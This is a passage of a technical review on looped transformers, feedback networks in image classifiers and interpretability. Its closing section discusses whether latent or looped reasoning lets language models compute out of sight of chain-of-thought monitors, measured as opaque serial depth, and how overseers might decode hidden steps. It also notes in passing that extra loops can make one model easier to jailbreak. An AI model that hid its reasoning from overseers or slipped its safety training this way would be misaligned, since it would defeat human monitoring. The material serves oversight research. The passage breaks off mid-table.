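h(0) = e, h(t+1) = B(h(t))

Other designs supply the text again at every loop, which researchers call input injection:

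h(t+1) = B(h(t) + e)

Huginn uses a variant that joins the two lists of numbers and passes them through a learned table of weights. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) calls the first design a carry loop, because only the looping activity carries the prompt forward, and the second a re-read loop.

In both designs, the top-down feedback runs from the block's last layer to its first. Unlike the feedback in predictive coding, it does not predict the input. The model is trained to predict the next token, not to reconstruct the embeddings, and the loop calculates no prediction error. Input injection does resemble Predify's feedforward drive, which also brings back the original input at every timestep.

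Every loop uses the same weights, so an operator can change the number of loops without retraining the model. Ouro always used four loops in training, while Huginn used a random number that averaged 32. At test time the operator can fix the number, match it to the length of the problem, or let the model stop once its prediction has settled.

### Combining facts in new ways

Some questions require a model to combine two facts. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is". A feedforward transformer typically identifies John Lennon in its early layers and Yoko Ono in later ones. If only the early layers store the fact about Lennon's marriage, the model has already passed them by the time it identifies Lennon. A loop can send that intermediate result back to the layers that store the second fact.

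Kohli and colleagues tested this with an invented world of 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts. They trained models on all the facts and on 273,600 two-step questions built from 95% of them. The test questions paired facts from the other 5%, which the models had never had to combine. The models had to answer without writing out any steps.

A four-layer feedforward transformer failed completely. The same four layers learned to answer the new questions after about 7,000 passes through the training data when run twice, and after about 2,000 when run four times. An eight-layer feedforward transformer used as much computation as the two-loop model and had twice as many layer weights, but it never succeeded. On the new questions, it could not identify the intermediate entity until about its seventh layer, which left too few layers to look up the second fact.

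So repeating the weights explains the result, because it makes every stored fact available at every stage. The number of weights and the amount of computation do not explain it. The eight-layer network could in principle have stored each fact twice, but training did not reward this for facts that the network only used alone.

### Longer chains than in training

Kohli and colleagues next asked whether more loops would let a model follow longer chains of facts. They used 200 entities and ten relations, and added longer chains to the training data only once a model could handle the shorter ones. When all the models were trained on chains of up to 12 steps, one trained with six loops reached 14 steps at test time. One trained with eight loops and another trained with a varying number, from two to eight, both reached 19. The models struggled with chains longer than those they had learned unless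 they ran more loops than in training.

Feedforward transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers, matched in computation to two, four and six loops, often learned longer chains than the four-layer version. But they learned shorter chains than the looped models of equal depth and did not generalise to chains longer than those in training. Computation was equal only during training, because at test time the looped models could run for longer while the feedforward models' depth was fixed. This flexibility is an advantage of looping, but the experiment doesn't show that loops use a given amount of computation better on the longest chains.

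The results also depended on the starting weights. Kohli and colleagues set them so that the block initially left its input unchanged. When five copies of a five-loop model were trained from ordinary starting weights instead, some solved longer chains when given more loops, some did not, and three became less accurate as the loops continued.

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) measured the limits of this ability. They trained small three-layer models on chains of up to 11 facts. One model received the text again at every loop and always ran one loop per token. The other received the text only once, and its figures below are for the number of loops that worked best at each length.

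| Steps in the chain | Model that re-reads the text | Model that reads it once |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (longest in training) | 100% | 96.9% |
| 19 | 70.3% | 40.6% |
| 29 | 1.6% | 3.1% |

Both models handled somewhat longer chains but failed almost completely at 29 steps. The designs differed in several other ways, so the table cannot isolate the effect of re-reading. Liang and colleagues also varied the difficulty of three tasks: chains of facts, repeated arithmetic and sequences of arbitrary functions. The re-reading design generalized beyond its training lengths in 20 of 22 settings, and the other design did so in 11.

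### Right answers from a shortcut

A correct answer to a long problem does not prove that the model followed every step. In the arithmetic task, a running value s changes according to

s ← (sx + 1) mod M

where each step supplies a new multiplier x, and "mod M" means the remainder after dividing by M. Suppose M is 50 and the last two multipliers are 10 and 5. The first produces 10s + 1, and the second produces 50s + 6, which always leaves a remainder of 6. A model that reads only the last two multipliers can therefore answer correctly however long the problem is.

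No such collapse occurs when M is prime and no multiplier is a multiple of it, because every step maps different values to different results. Liang and colleagues found that the re-reading model extended to longer problems for all five composite values of M but only one of the three primes. The other model succeeded for four of the composite values and none of the primes.

Kohli and colleagues found the same problem with chains of facts. In an early version of their experiment, models trained on up to 40 steps seemed to handle 80. The researchers then replaced parts of the models' internal activity and found that the answer depended mainly on the last few relations in the chain. To remove this shortcut, they rebuilt the data so that no relation led from two different entities to the same one. The 19-step result comes from this harder version.

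### Drift beyond the training range

Running more loops than a model used in training can also make it worse at ordinary text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rectified Looped Transformer*, trained two language models with eight loops each, then measured their perplexity with different numbers of loops. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is, so lower is better.

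| Loops at test time | Standard loop | Modified loop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.60 | 13.85 |
| 4 | 13.01 | 11.76 |
| 8 (as in training) | 11.08 | 10.82 |
| 32 | 57.72 | 17.72 |

In the standard model, each loop's output replaces its input, and the activity grew to about five times its first-loop size by the eighth loop. The modified model moves only part of the way towards each new output until the last loop. With four loops, it moves a quarter of the way, then a third, then half, then all the way. Choosing more loops makes the early steps smaller, which limits the growth.

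Smaller steps also limit how far an early error can grow. If the block can enlarge a small error by up to 20% each time it runs, 32 loops could multiply the error by about 340 in the standard design but by only about 2.2 in the modified one. These are worst cases, but the modified model was also more robust in noise tests. When Li and colleagues added noise about half as large as the block's output at every loop, perplexity rose by a factor of about 17 in the standard model and 1.8 in the modified one. They did not test a feedforward model.

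Some released models drift as well. Blayney and colleagues ran four of them for 128 loops. The activity of Huginn and two others soon settled, but Ouro's kept changing. The three that settled use input injection, which Ouro lacks, though Ouro's normalisation layers may also contribute to its drift. In randomly initialised networks, Blayney and colleagues found that Ouro's arrangement of these layers remained unstable even with injection.

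### Extra loops that spoil a correct answer

A model can reach the right answer and then lose it with more loops, which researchers call overthinking. Kohli and colleagues tracked the correct entity's lead over its nearest competitor in their models' outputs. This lead grew for a number of loops, peaked and then shrank. It peaked lower on longer chains, so a smaller drop was enough to change the answer. The accuracy of Liang and colleagues' read-once model on 19-step chains fell from 40.6% after 15 loops to 23.4% after 30.

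Ouro shows a milder version of this on ordinary prompts. When Olszowiec and colleagues ran the smaller model for six loops instead of four, its accuracy at predicting the next token of the prompt fell from 60.5% to 58.0%. In the version tuned for reasoning, the loops changed more first guesses from right to wrong (9.1%) than from wrong to right (7.0%). Huginn never got worse, but the researchers ran it for only 16 loops, half its training average, so this did not test excessive looping.

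A stopping rule can avoid some of the damage. Kohli and colleagues ended the loop only when the model's predictions had almost stopped changing and the model was fairly confident. Using the first condition alone often ended the loop too soon, while the model was still uncertain.

Stopping at the right time does not help if an earlier step has gone wrong. Liang and colleagues' re-reading model made an intermediate error on 21 of 64 chains with 19 steps. It later returned to the correct path on two of these 21 but never stayed on it, and it gave the right final answer on only one. The hope that a loop will correct its own mistakes motivates much of the work on vision, but these results give it little support.

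Accumulated errors alone do not explain the collapse at 29 steps. If every step were equally likely to go wrong and no error were repaired, 70.3% accuracy at 19 steps would imply an error rate of about 1.8% per step. Accuracy at 29 steps would then be about 58%, but it was 1.6%. The individual steps must have become less reliable on the longer problems.

Liang and colleagues traced part of the cause to the position in the text where the re-reading model keeps its running result. They gave the model pairs of problems with the same first 19 steps. In each pair, one problem ended there and the other continued to step 29. On steps 12 to 19 of the longer problem, average accuracy was 5.5%. When they copied in the running result from the shorter problem just before each step, accuracy rose to 83.6%. The extra text had therefore damaged the running result well before the model reached the extra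 steps.

### Stable but wrong

Making the loop settle prevents drift, but the state it settles in also has to depend on the problem. A loop with a single number shows why. With input injection, suppose each loop computes

h ← 0.5h + e

The number settles at 2 if e is 1 and at 6 if e is 3, whatever its starting value. Without injection, the rule h ← 0.5h shrinks every starting number to zero, so the loop is stable but loses all information about the question.

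Labovich (2026) proves more generally, in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, that for almost any choice of weights, a loop without injection has only separate resting points that the input cannot move. The input can only influence which one the loop reaches. The one-number loop used earlier to illustrate vanishing gradients, which always ended at 1 or −1, has this limitation.

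Labovich trained small models to compute running totals over strings of 32 bits, then tested them on strings of 512. Every version without injection scored 0%. On chess and sudoku, where harder problems use the same size of board, models without injection had some success but never came close to the best models with it.

Injection lets the resting point vary with the input but does not make it correct. If the right answer for e = 3 were 7, the loop above would still settle at 6, and more loops would only bring it closer to that wrong answer. A settled model can likewise stop improving while it still makes many errors. Olszowiec and colleagues report that in LoopUS, a carry loop with a built-in smoothing step, a single loop raised accuracy at predicting prompt tokens from 24.0% to 42.1%, and the next 18 loops made no real difference. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because text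 is only partly predictable.

Labovich argues that a model can safely run for any number of loops only if it reaches a correct resting point. Kohli and colleagues' models handled 19-step chains without injection, but the right answer's lead over the alternatives peaked and then shrank as looping continued, so the models succeeded by stopping in time. The same study found that injection did not prevent overthinking on its task.

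### Does this count as robustness?

Longer problems are out-of-distribution in the sense used here because they are longer than any in the training data. They still use familiar symbols and the same rule, and their text is uncorrupted. Success on them is evidence that the model learned a reusable procedure, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle a misspelled word or a misleading sentence.

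Adding noise inside the loop gives only indirect evidence about robustness. Olszowiec and colleagues added random noise to the activity that enters the loop at the last position of the prompt. Noise four times as large as that activity made every carry loop produce broken or irrelevant text, while noise fifty times as large left the re-read loops mostly unaffected. However, re-read loops start from random activity even in training, and they received a clean copy of the prompt at every loop. In a carry loop, the same noise damages the prompt itself. But if a user misspelled a word, a re-read loop would receive the same misspelling every time.

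Direct tests on corrupted or adversarial text are rare, and none of the studies discussed here compares a looped language model with a feedforward one of matched size and training on the same altered text. The closest tests measure whether looped models refuse harmful requests, which is a different skill from reading damaged text correctly. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that Ouro gave fewer harmful answers with more loops, even at five to eight loops. But *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that more loops can make Ouro easier to manipulate with requests worded to get past its safety training.

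## What a feedback path reveals about an image classifier

A person can easily see an image classifier's input image and output label, but not what happens in between. Top-down connections seem to offer a view inside because they carry the network's high-level prediction back towards the pixels. If the prediction is "cat", the descending signal should form a picture of a cat, or at least a map of where its features should be. An observer could compare this with the photograph and easily spot a mistake, such as whiskers where the photograph has leaves.

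Pang and colleagues' network came close to this ideal when it classified an illusion as a real square, because its reconstruction contained the same error as its label.

A recognisable picture makes a network transparent only if its details come from the guess and not from somewhere else in the system. The guess also has to mean what its label suggests, and it has to affect the decision the picture is meant to explain.

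### From a wrong answer to a right one

CNN-F, which regenerates an image or its early features from the label scores, provides some of the most appealing pictures. Huang and colleagues examined it with Grad-CAM, a common method for drawing heat maps over images. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps Aₖ in a chosen layer and computes

map = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAₖ)

where the weight wₖ is the average gradient of a label's score with respect to Aₖ. Bright areas mark activity that counts in favour of that label.

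In the examples, CNN-F misclassifies an attacked picture of clothing on its first iteration and classifies it correctly on the second. The heat map first covers the whole object or the whole image, then concentrates on particular features. It narrows in the same way on clean, blurred and noisy pictures. For the blurred and noisy ones, the feedback also produces images that resemble the clean originals.

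These are selected examples, and Huang and colleagues don't report how often the maps change this way or whether hiding a highlighted region would change the answer. Grad-CAM also works on ordinary feedforward networks, so the heat maps don't require a feedback path. The feedback path does produce the restored images, but only when it reaches the pixels. In the CIFAR-10 tests, CNN-F instead rebuilds features from an early stage of the network, which a person cannot view without a further decoder.

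### Heat maps on noisy photographs

*Analysing the impact of brain-inspired predictive coding dynamics* (Choksi, Zalaffi and colleagues, 2025) compares Grad-CAM heat maps from a version of VGG16 with Predify's predictive-coding feedback to hand-checked outlines of the objects in many ImageNet photographs. Each map's score is the area it shares with the object divided by the total area the two cover, so a perfect match scores 1.

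On 2,000 photographs, the average score was about 0.30 before the feedback began. It rose to at most about 0.31 over the first few timesteps, then fell. The researchers suggest that the settings may have been poorly tuned or that the network had not yet settled. When they added feedback to one block at a time, the score changed by at most about 2%, with the clearest improvements in the earlier blocks.

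Feedback helped more on noisier images. It made little difference with light noise, but with heavy noise, strong feedback raised the overlap by up to roughly a tenth of its starting value. This agrees with Alamia and colleagues' finding that noisier images need stronger feedback.

However, the researchers calculated every map for the correct label, even when the network gave a different one. In the earlier Predify tests, Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 made VGG16 misclassify about 64% of photographs. If the noise in the new study was on the same scale, most of the maps at that level show evidence for an answer that the network did not give. Someone using the classifier would not know the correct label, so they could not draw these maps.

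As with Lelekas and colleagues' heat maps, a closer fit to the object does not make a map more faithful. Choksi, Zalaffi and colleagues acknowledge that their results are only as good as Grad-CAM, which they chose over Predify's own reconstructions because reconstructions don't isolate the information that distinguishes classes. This counts against the simplest version of the argument for transparency, since those reconstructions are what the feedback connections produce.

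A feedforward classifier has one heat map for each label and layer, but after ten timesteps this network has eleven, and they differ. A researcher has to choose the timestep before looking at the maps, because the most convincing map may reveal little about the final answer.

### Feedback through parts of objects

A more interpretable loop might send down information about parts that people recognise. Xiao, Kortylewski and colleagues (2019), in *TDAPNet*, built one to recognise partly hidden objects. They grouped the activity in a later layer of VGG16 into 512 typical patterns, most of which correspond to parts of objects, such as a wheel. At each position (i, j), the network compares its activity f with every pattern dₖ and keeps the strength of the best match:

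aᵢⱼ = ReLU(maxₖ fᵢⱼ · dₖ)

It then limits the extreme values, enlarges the map and multiplies an early layer's activity by the result. When the signal passes upwards again, places that don't resemble any known part contribute less.

The researchers trained the network on unobstructed vehicles and tested it on vehicles behind boxes, textures and other objects. VGG16 averaged 81.8% accuracy. A version that used the map only to compare visible parts with stored examples of each vehicle reached 92.1%, and three rounds of feedback raised this to 92.8%. Feedback therefore accounted for less than one point of the 11-point improvement, although it helped more when other objects hid 60–80% of the vehicle, raising accuracy from 74.5% to 79.8%.

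Xiao and colleagues call the feedback explainable, but the formula keeps only the strength of the best match and discards k, the number that identifies the part. A wheel and a window that match equally well produce the same feedback signal. The formula also omits the network's prediction, so a wheel gets a high value whether the current prediction is "bus" or "bicycle". An observer could record which pattern matched at each position, but only by reading the later layer directly, which requires no feedback.

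The map does accurately show where the loop suppressed the network's early activity, because the network multiplies that activity by the map. The suppressed areas appear dark, and in one example they cover parrots in front of the object. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether seeing the map helps people predict the network's answers.

### A narrower focus with lower accuracy

Fein-Ashley, Kannan and Prasanna (2024), in *Contextual Feedback Loops*, start their feedback from the network's answer. The network compresses its output into a short list of numbers z, called a context vector, and uses it to adjust the activity h in each layer:

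h ← γ(z) ⊙ h + β(z)

Here γ scales each feature and β shifts it. Training determines what the numbers in z represent, and none of them has a name.

The evidence for transparency is a single figure of attention maps after zero to three rounds of feedback. Attention is broad at first, then narrows to a few details. Fein-Ashley and colleagues write that looking at the maps gives "deeper insights into why iterative refinement proves effective". But the smallest of their vision transformers scored 79.4% on ImageNet without feedback, 80.7% after one round, 80.3% after two and 80.0% after three. Attention kept narrowing after the first round while accuracy fell, so narrower focus alone cannot explain why feedback helps. They report no experiment that changes z or hides the highlighted details.

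### Readable gradients without a loop

Feedforward networks can also produce maps that people find easy to read. A gradient saliency map shows how strongly a label's score responds to a small change in each pixel. The map usually looks like noise for an ordinary classifier, but it tends to show the object's shape after adversarial training. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) argues that this is a general property of very robust networks, not just a side effect of adversarial training.

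A linear classifier shows why robustness and transparency might go together. An attack can shift the classifier's score in proportion to the sum of the weights' absolute values, so adversarial training penalises that sum. Many weights shrink to zero, and a pixel keeps its weight only if it helps classification enough to outweigh the penalty. The gradient of a linear score is its list of weights, so the saliency map becomes mostly blank, with the most useful pixels standing out.

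Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended this explanation to networks with one hidden layer. They proved that, among equally accurate classifiers, a close variant of adversarial training favours those with small gradients as the data and the network grow and ε shrinks at a suitable rate. In experiments with much deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, more of the gradient's entries were close to zero after adversarial training, even when ε was so small that accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

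Feedback could therefore make a network's maps clearer just by making the network more robust. To show that the feedback path contributes something beyond robustness, researchers would have to compare the maps with those of an equally robust feedforward network. Huang and colleagues' pictures do not include this comparison.

The connection between robustness and readable maps is fairly loose, however, so a clear map is weak evidence that a network is robust. Lunk and colleagues found that training against attacks did not make the gradients sparser when the attacks were limited in total change instead of the change to each pixel. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports readable gradients in networks that gained little robustness because their adversarial training used a very small ε.

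A clear map may also be a poor explanation. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that claims about robust networks matching human vision rest mostly on visualisations. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) provides some quantitative support, as gradients from adversarially trained networks did better on two tests of how well a map identifies important pixels. But *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that adversarial training can make explanations change noticeably even when changes to the image don't alter the prediction.

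### Where the detail in a picture comes from

A regenerated picture combines the network's guess with the decoder's weights and any details saved during the forward pass. CNN-F saves many of these details in its switches. If the network mistakes a sandal for a bag, the picture it generates from "bag" may still have the outline of a sandal, because the sandal image set the switches.

CNN-F's downward rule reverses the filters and blocks the inactive units, which is exactly what backpropagation does when it carries a gradient through a convolution and a ReLU. Apart from normalisation, CNN-F's first generated picture is the gradient of half the sum of the squared label scores, which anyone can calculate for a feedforward classifier. CNN-F adds training that makes this picture resemble the input image, and later rounds that use the picture.

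A picture can look like an explanation even when it hardly depends on the network. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes an experiment in which researchers replaced a classifier's weights with random ones. Maps from guided backpropagation, which blocks negative signals on the way down, stayed much the same. Plain gradients changed a lot, which is encouraging for CNN-F because its rule is closer to plain gradients than to guided backpropagation. The original study, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), also showed that a simple edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces pictures very similar to those from some explanation methods. It concludes that looking at the pictures is not enough to tell whether they depend on the network.

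Separate decoders can also produce pictures from feedforward networks. *Readout Representation* (2025) describes images reconstructed from the features of VGG19, a relative of VGG16. Reconstructions from early and middle layers stayed close to the original photograph even after the researchers heavily disturbed the features. That is impressive image recovery, but a picture that stays close to the original despite such large changes may also not show the smaller changes that decide between two labels.

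*Hierarchical Feature-level Reverse Propagation for Post-Training Neural Networks* (2025) comes even closer to CNN-F's before-and-after maps. Its method takes a trained network and rebuilds the features that would favour the correct label. In two misclassified CIFAR-10 pictures, the heat map then moved to a cat's eye and whiskers in one and a dog's tail in the other. The network needed no feedback loop to produce these maps, but the researchers had to supply the correct label.

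### What a named unit contains

Even if a picture comes entirely from a high-level unit called "cat" or "striped", the name may not describe everything the unit represents. The best evidence comes from concept bottleneck models, which are usually feedforward. In one layer of these networks, each unit must predict a named concept, such as "bone spurs present", and the network calculates its final answer from that layer alone. This design is meant to let a person read the concepts and correct any that are wrong.

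Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested whether a concept unit carries information beyond its concept. They trained models to grade arthritis from X-rays, each with only one concept unit. If the unit carried only its concept, the model could predict the grade no better than one given the concept's true value. Models given the true value had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. When they trained the concept unit and the final prediction together, the errors were 0.44 to 0.50, so the unit must have carried extra information about the grade. It can do so because its activity is a continuous number, which can differ between two X-rays with the same concept value.

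Training the two stages separately largely removed this advantage, with errors between 0.58 and 0.79. This matters for feedback networks such as CNN-F because they learn to classify and reconstruct at the same time. Small differences among the label scores that CNN-F sends down can also carry details that the labels don't describe.

The leak can include information that is useless for the task. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trained networks to classify objects by shape in simple computer-generated scenes. The scene's orientation was not one of the concepts and was irrelevant to the answer, but the concept units still removed about 21% of the uncertainty about orientation, beyond what the concepts revealed. In an ordinary network without named concepts, the figure was about 43%.

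Almudévar and colleagues trace the problem to the training goal, which rewards each unit for predicting its concept but not for excluding other information. They added a penalty for any activity that the concept alone could not predict. This reduced the leak of orientation information to zero, and with a weak penalty the network still named every shape correctly. With a strong penalty, its accuracy fell to about 30%, because the concepts alone provided little information about the shape. On CIFAR-10, even the strong penalty removed only a small part of the leak.

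These leaks also interfere with corrections. When Almudévar and colleagues replaced several concept predictions in an ordinary concept bottleneck model with the true values, the model's final answers sometimes got worse. Changing a unit called "striped" also changes any other information the unit carries.

### Changing the concept to test the explanation

*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) separates methods that find associations from methods that intervene inside a network. Most of the pictures above show associations. A fair test of feedback would change a high-level concept while keeping the image the same, then compare the effects with an observer's predictions. The observer would use the picture to predict in advance which early units will change, in which direction, and whether the label will change too. Random changes of the same size would show how often such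 predictions come true by chance.

The test also needs a feedforward classifier with a separate decoder, trained on the same images and about equally robust. A very small example shows why. Suppose an image provides stripe evidence x = 0.4, and an early unit h starts at that value. A higher unit c, named "stripes", copies it. Feedback then sets

h = x + 0.5c = 0.6

and the network answers "zebra" because h is above 0.5. Otherwise it would answer "horse". The descending signal, 0.5c = 0.2, appears to the observer as faint stripes.

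A second network has no loop. It labels an image "zebra" if 1.5h is above 0.5, and a separate decoder draws 0.5c for the observer. A third, also feedforward, labels an image "zebra" if h + 0.5c is above 0.5. For any given image, all three networks produce the same label and the same picture. The table shows what happens when the experimenter sets c to zero.

| Network | Early unit h | Drawn stripes | Answer |
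|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 0.6 → 0.4 | 0.2 → 0 | Zebra → horse |
| Feedforward, separate decoder | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.2 → 0 | Zebra → zebra |
| Feedforward, concept used in decision | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.2 → 0 | Zebra → horse |

The stripes disappear from the picture in all three cases, but in the second network they did not affect the answer. In the third, a concept can cause a decision without any feedback. Only the first network lets the concept change the early unit. The particular advantage of a feedback path is therefore that it lets an observer test how a high-level guess changes the way the network processes the image. This is narrower than the original hope of seeing why the network chose a label.

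Passing this test would not show that c responds only to stripes. Suppose c also rises by 0.3 whenever the image contains grass. For a horse with x = 0.25 on bare ground, c is 0.25 and h ends at 0.375, so the network correctly answers "horse". On grass, c is 0.55 and h ends at 0.525, so the answer becomes "zebra". Setting c to zero would correct the mistake, and an observer would wrongly conclude that stripes caused it. The experimenter therefore also has to change the background alone and check whether c changes.

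Researchers have built systems that could be tested this way. *Mid Vision Feedback* (2023) describes a network in which each high-level context has its own table of weights. When someone selects a context, the network uses that table to transform its middle-layer features. This made the network more accurate and its answers more consistent with the context. Training is designed to push the features for different contexts apart, so selecting a new context is bound to change something, but whether people can predict the change is a harder question.

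*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) offers a way to make those predictions more precise. It explains a visual feature by comparing two reconstructions, one with the feature's activity reduced and one with it increased, and looking for the property that consistently changes between them. Applied to a classifier, the same procedure could also record whether the label changes when that property does.

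## Whether looping makes a language model's reasoning harder to read

An image classifier outputs only a label, so a picture from its feedback path gives people something more to examine, even if the picture is unreliable. A language model, however, can already write out its reasoning in words. If looping lets it do the same reasoning without writing it out, people may lose information they used to have.

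### Feeding back words or vectors

Suppose a model has to calculate (17 + 25) × 3. If it first writes "17 + 25 = 42", that text becomes part of its input, and it only has to multiply 42 by 3. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. If the model had written 43 instead, a reader could see the mistake.

A looped transformer might do the addition on one pass through its repeating block and the multiplication on the next. The intermediate result, 42, returns to the start of the block encoded in a list of thousands of numbers, with no label. Coconut and CODI, two methods for training models to reason without words, use a different loop. The model processes several extra positions after the question, and its last-layer vector at each position becomes the input at the next, whereas an ordinary chatbot would first reduce that vector to a single token.

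Someone with access to the vectors can try to decode them, usually with the logit lens, which passes a vector through the model's output layer to see which tokens score highest. If "42" ranks first after one loop, the model has probably done the addition.

Overseers already use written reasoning, which they can read without such a tool. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that reading it lets people check AI systems for signs of intent to misbehave. They also call the method imperfect and possibly fragile, and ask developers to consider how design decisions affect it.

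### How much work fits between readable words

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a measure of how much step-by-step computation a model can do without producing readable output. They break the computation into simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and look for chains in which each operation depends on the result of the one before. The model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain between one readable point and the next. Operations that run in parallel don't lengthen the chain.

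Strictly, the definition refers to the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Researchers usually can't find that circuit, so published figures are upper limits on its depth.

Their smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by its weights and applies a ReLU, which takes two operations in a row. The second multiplies, adds the four products in two rounds of pairs and applies a ReLU, which takes four. The output layer multiplies and then adds in two rounds, which takes three, so the total depth is 9.

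Suppose this network runs ten times, with each output becoming the next input. The computation is the same in every row of the table, but the opaque serial depth depends on which outputs people can read.

| Readable outputs | Longest chain overall | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 90 | 9 |
| Every fifth | 90 | 45 |
| Only the last | 90 | 90 |

For a standard transformer, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give the approximation

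depth ≈ L × (4 log₂d + log₂S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of the vector at each position, S is the number of tokens in the text, and the logarithms are rounded up. The logarithms appear because adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂n rounds. A model with 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 4,920.

If this model writes out 1,000 tokens of reasoning, its opaque serial depth is still 4,920, because people can read every token. If it runs all its layers twice before each token, the depth doubles to 9,840. If it takes 1,000 hidden steps in the style of Coconut, the depth rises to 4.92 million. A few loops therefore add far less depth than a long series of hidden steps. Looping 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as a feedforward model with 120 layers. But Sheffield and colleagues say that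 even a doubling would match years of growth in ordinary models.

Attention normally gives each position only the vectors that earlier positions saved at the same layer and loop, so a hidden chain of computation can move up through the layers or across to later tokens, but never back down. One variant of the looped transformer would let the first loop at a new token use vectors saved from the last loop at an earlier token. The chain could then pass through the whole model again at every token, and the depth of computation would grow in proportion to the length of the text.

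Opaque serial depth limits how much hidden reasoning a model can do, but the model may do less. Once a loop's activity has settled, as it soon did in three of the four models Blayney and colleagues studied, further loops do no new reasoning.

The depth measure also depends on judging what people can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether someone can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone. Sheffield and colleagues instead set rules that people can apply before training. Under these rules, written tokens count as readable if the model first learned them from material people understand and nobody has since given them a different kind of content. Reasoning that later turns into gibberish still counts as readable, so a low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the reasoning.

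### Several hidden steps for each written token

A looped model that writes out its reasoning can still leave most of it unwritten. Zhou and Lu (2026) prove in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* that this is possible for any computation. They start with a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and writes one token per step. They then construct a looped transformer that performs L steps in L loops before writing each token, so it needs only 1/L as many tokens. Its number of weights doesn't grow with L.

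With L = 12, for example, a calculation of 1,200 steps produces 100 tokens, each recording the state after another twelve steps. The record is accurate but omits the steps in between. In this construction, a reader who knows the machine's rules could work them out. A person reading an argument in English has no such rules to work from, and an important step might be missing between two sentences.

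The construction shows what the weights could do but doesn't show that training would produce such weights. Its tokens are machine states rather than words, and it assumes that the memory starts with suitable values. Zhou and Lu label their suggestions about real language models as conjectures. One is that large gaps may be hard to learn, because ordinary training rewards the model for predicting the written tokens and doesn't directly guide the steps between them.

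### Decoding hidden arithmetic

The most encouraging attempt to read latent reasoning is Dilgren and Wiegreffe's *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026). They trained GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B with both Coconut and CODI, using six hidden steps, on one set of arithmetic problems and two sets of logic puzzles.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe first cut the hidden steps short to test whether the models needed them. On the logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no hidden steps. Models trained to write out their reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of it. Only the arithmetic problems required hidden steps, so they tried to decode the steps for those problems.

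They applied the logit lens to each hidden vector, kept the ten highest-ranked tokens and searched them for a complete correct solution. One problem asked how long someone spent on three ten-minute crosswords and eight five-minute sudokus. The top-ranked tokens included 30 (the minutes spent on crosswords), then 40 (the minutes spent on sudokus), then 70 (the total). Across the models, the search found a complete solution for 65–93% of the problems they answered correctly.

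This search requires someone to know the right solution in advance, which an overseer often won't. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore developed a second method that proposes steps from the decoded tokens, changes the numbers in the question and checks whether the tokens change as expected. It found a verified chain of steps for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. This is a serious limitation because an overseer most needs an explanation when something has gone wrong.

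Readable hidden steps are also less reassuring if the model gains little from them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained other models that could answer immediately, use hidden steps or write out their reasoning. On arithmetic, hidden steps were better than an immediate answer by at most 5.9 percentage points, and were slightly worse in two of four cases. Written reasoning was better than hidden steps in all four, by 3.5 to 29.3 points. If later models use hidden steps much better, those steps may be harder to decode.

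The result was less encouraging for Huginn, a larger looped model. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside the Loop* that Lu and colleagues (2025) decoded Huginn and found little evidence that each loop adds a step to a chain of reasoning. Huginn may not reason in steps, or it may represent them in a form the decoding method misses. Dilgren and Wiegreffe add that the 2025 study looked for intermediate results instead of whole solutions, and only in problems the model answered correctly.

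### Patterns that appear without the loop

A step decoded from a looped model may not depend on the loop. Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested this by comparing Coconut and CODI with similar models that lacked a supposedly essential part, all starting from GPT-2 Small. The most useful control followed Coconut's training schedule but received fixed, learned tokens at the extra positions, so no vector returned from the last layer to the first.

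Earlier research found that Coconut's hidden steps seem to represent several routes through a logic puzzle at once, with the right one gradually becoming more likely. The control without feedback showed the same pattern. In a version of Coconut that kept the feedback but had a disrupted training schedule, the right route instead became less likely over the steps. The training schedule therefore explains the pattern better than the feedback does.

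Decoded arithmetic raised the same problem. The control's hidden positions matched the correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did, though the control was much less accurate. In every model, the decoded results followed the order of the written solution less and less closely at later steps.

Aswal and colleagues then removed the extra positions entirely. The table shows accuracy with and without them.

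| Model | Logic, with | Logic, without | Arithmetic, with | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
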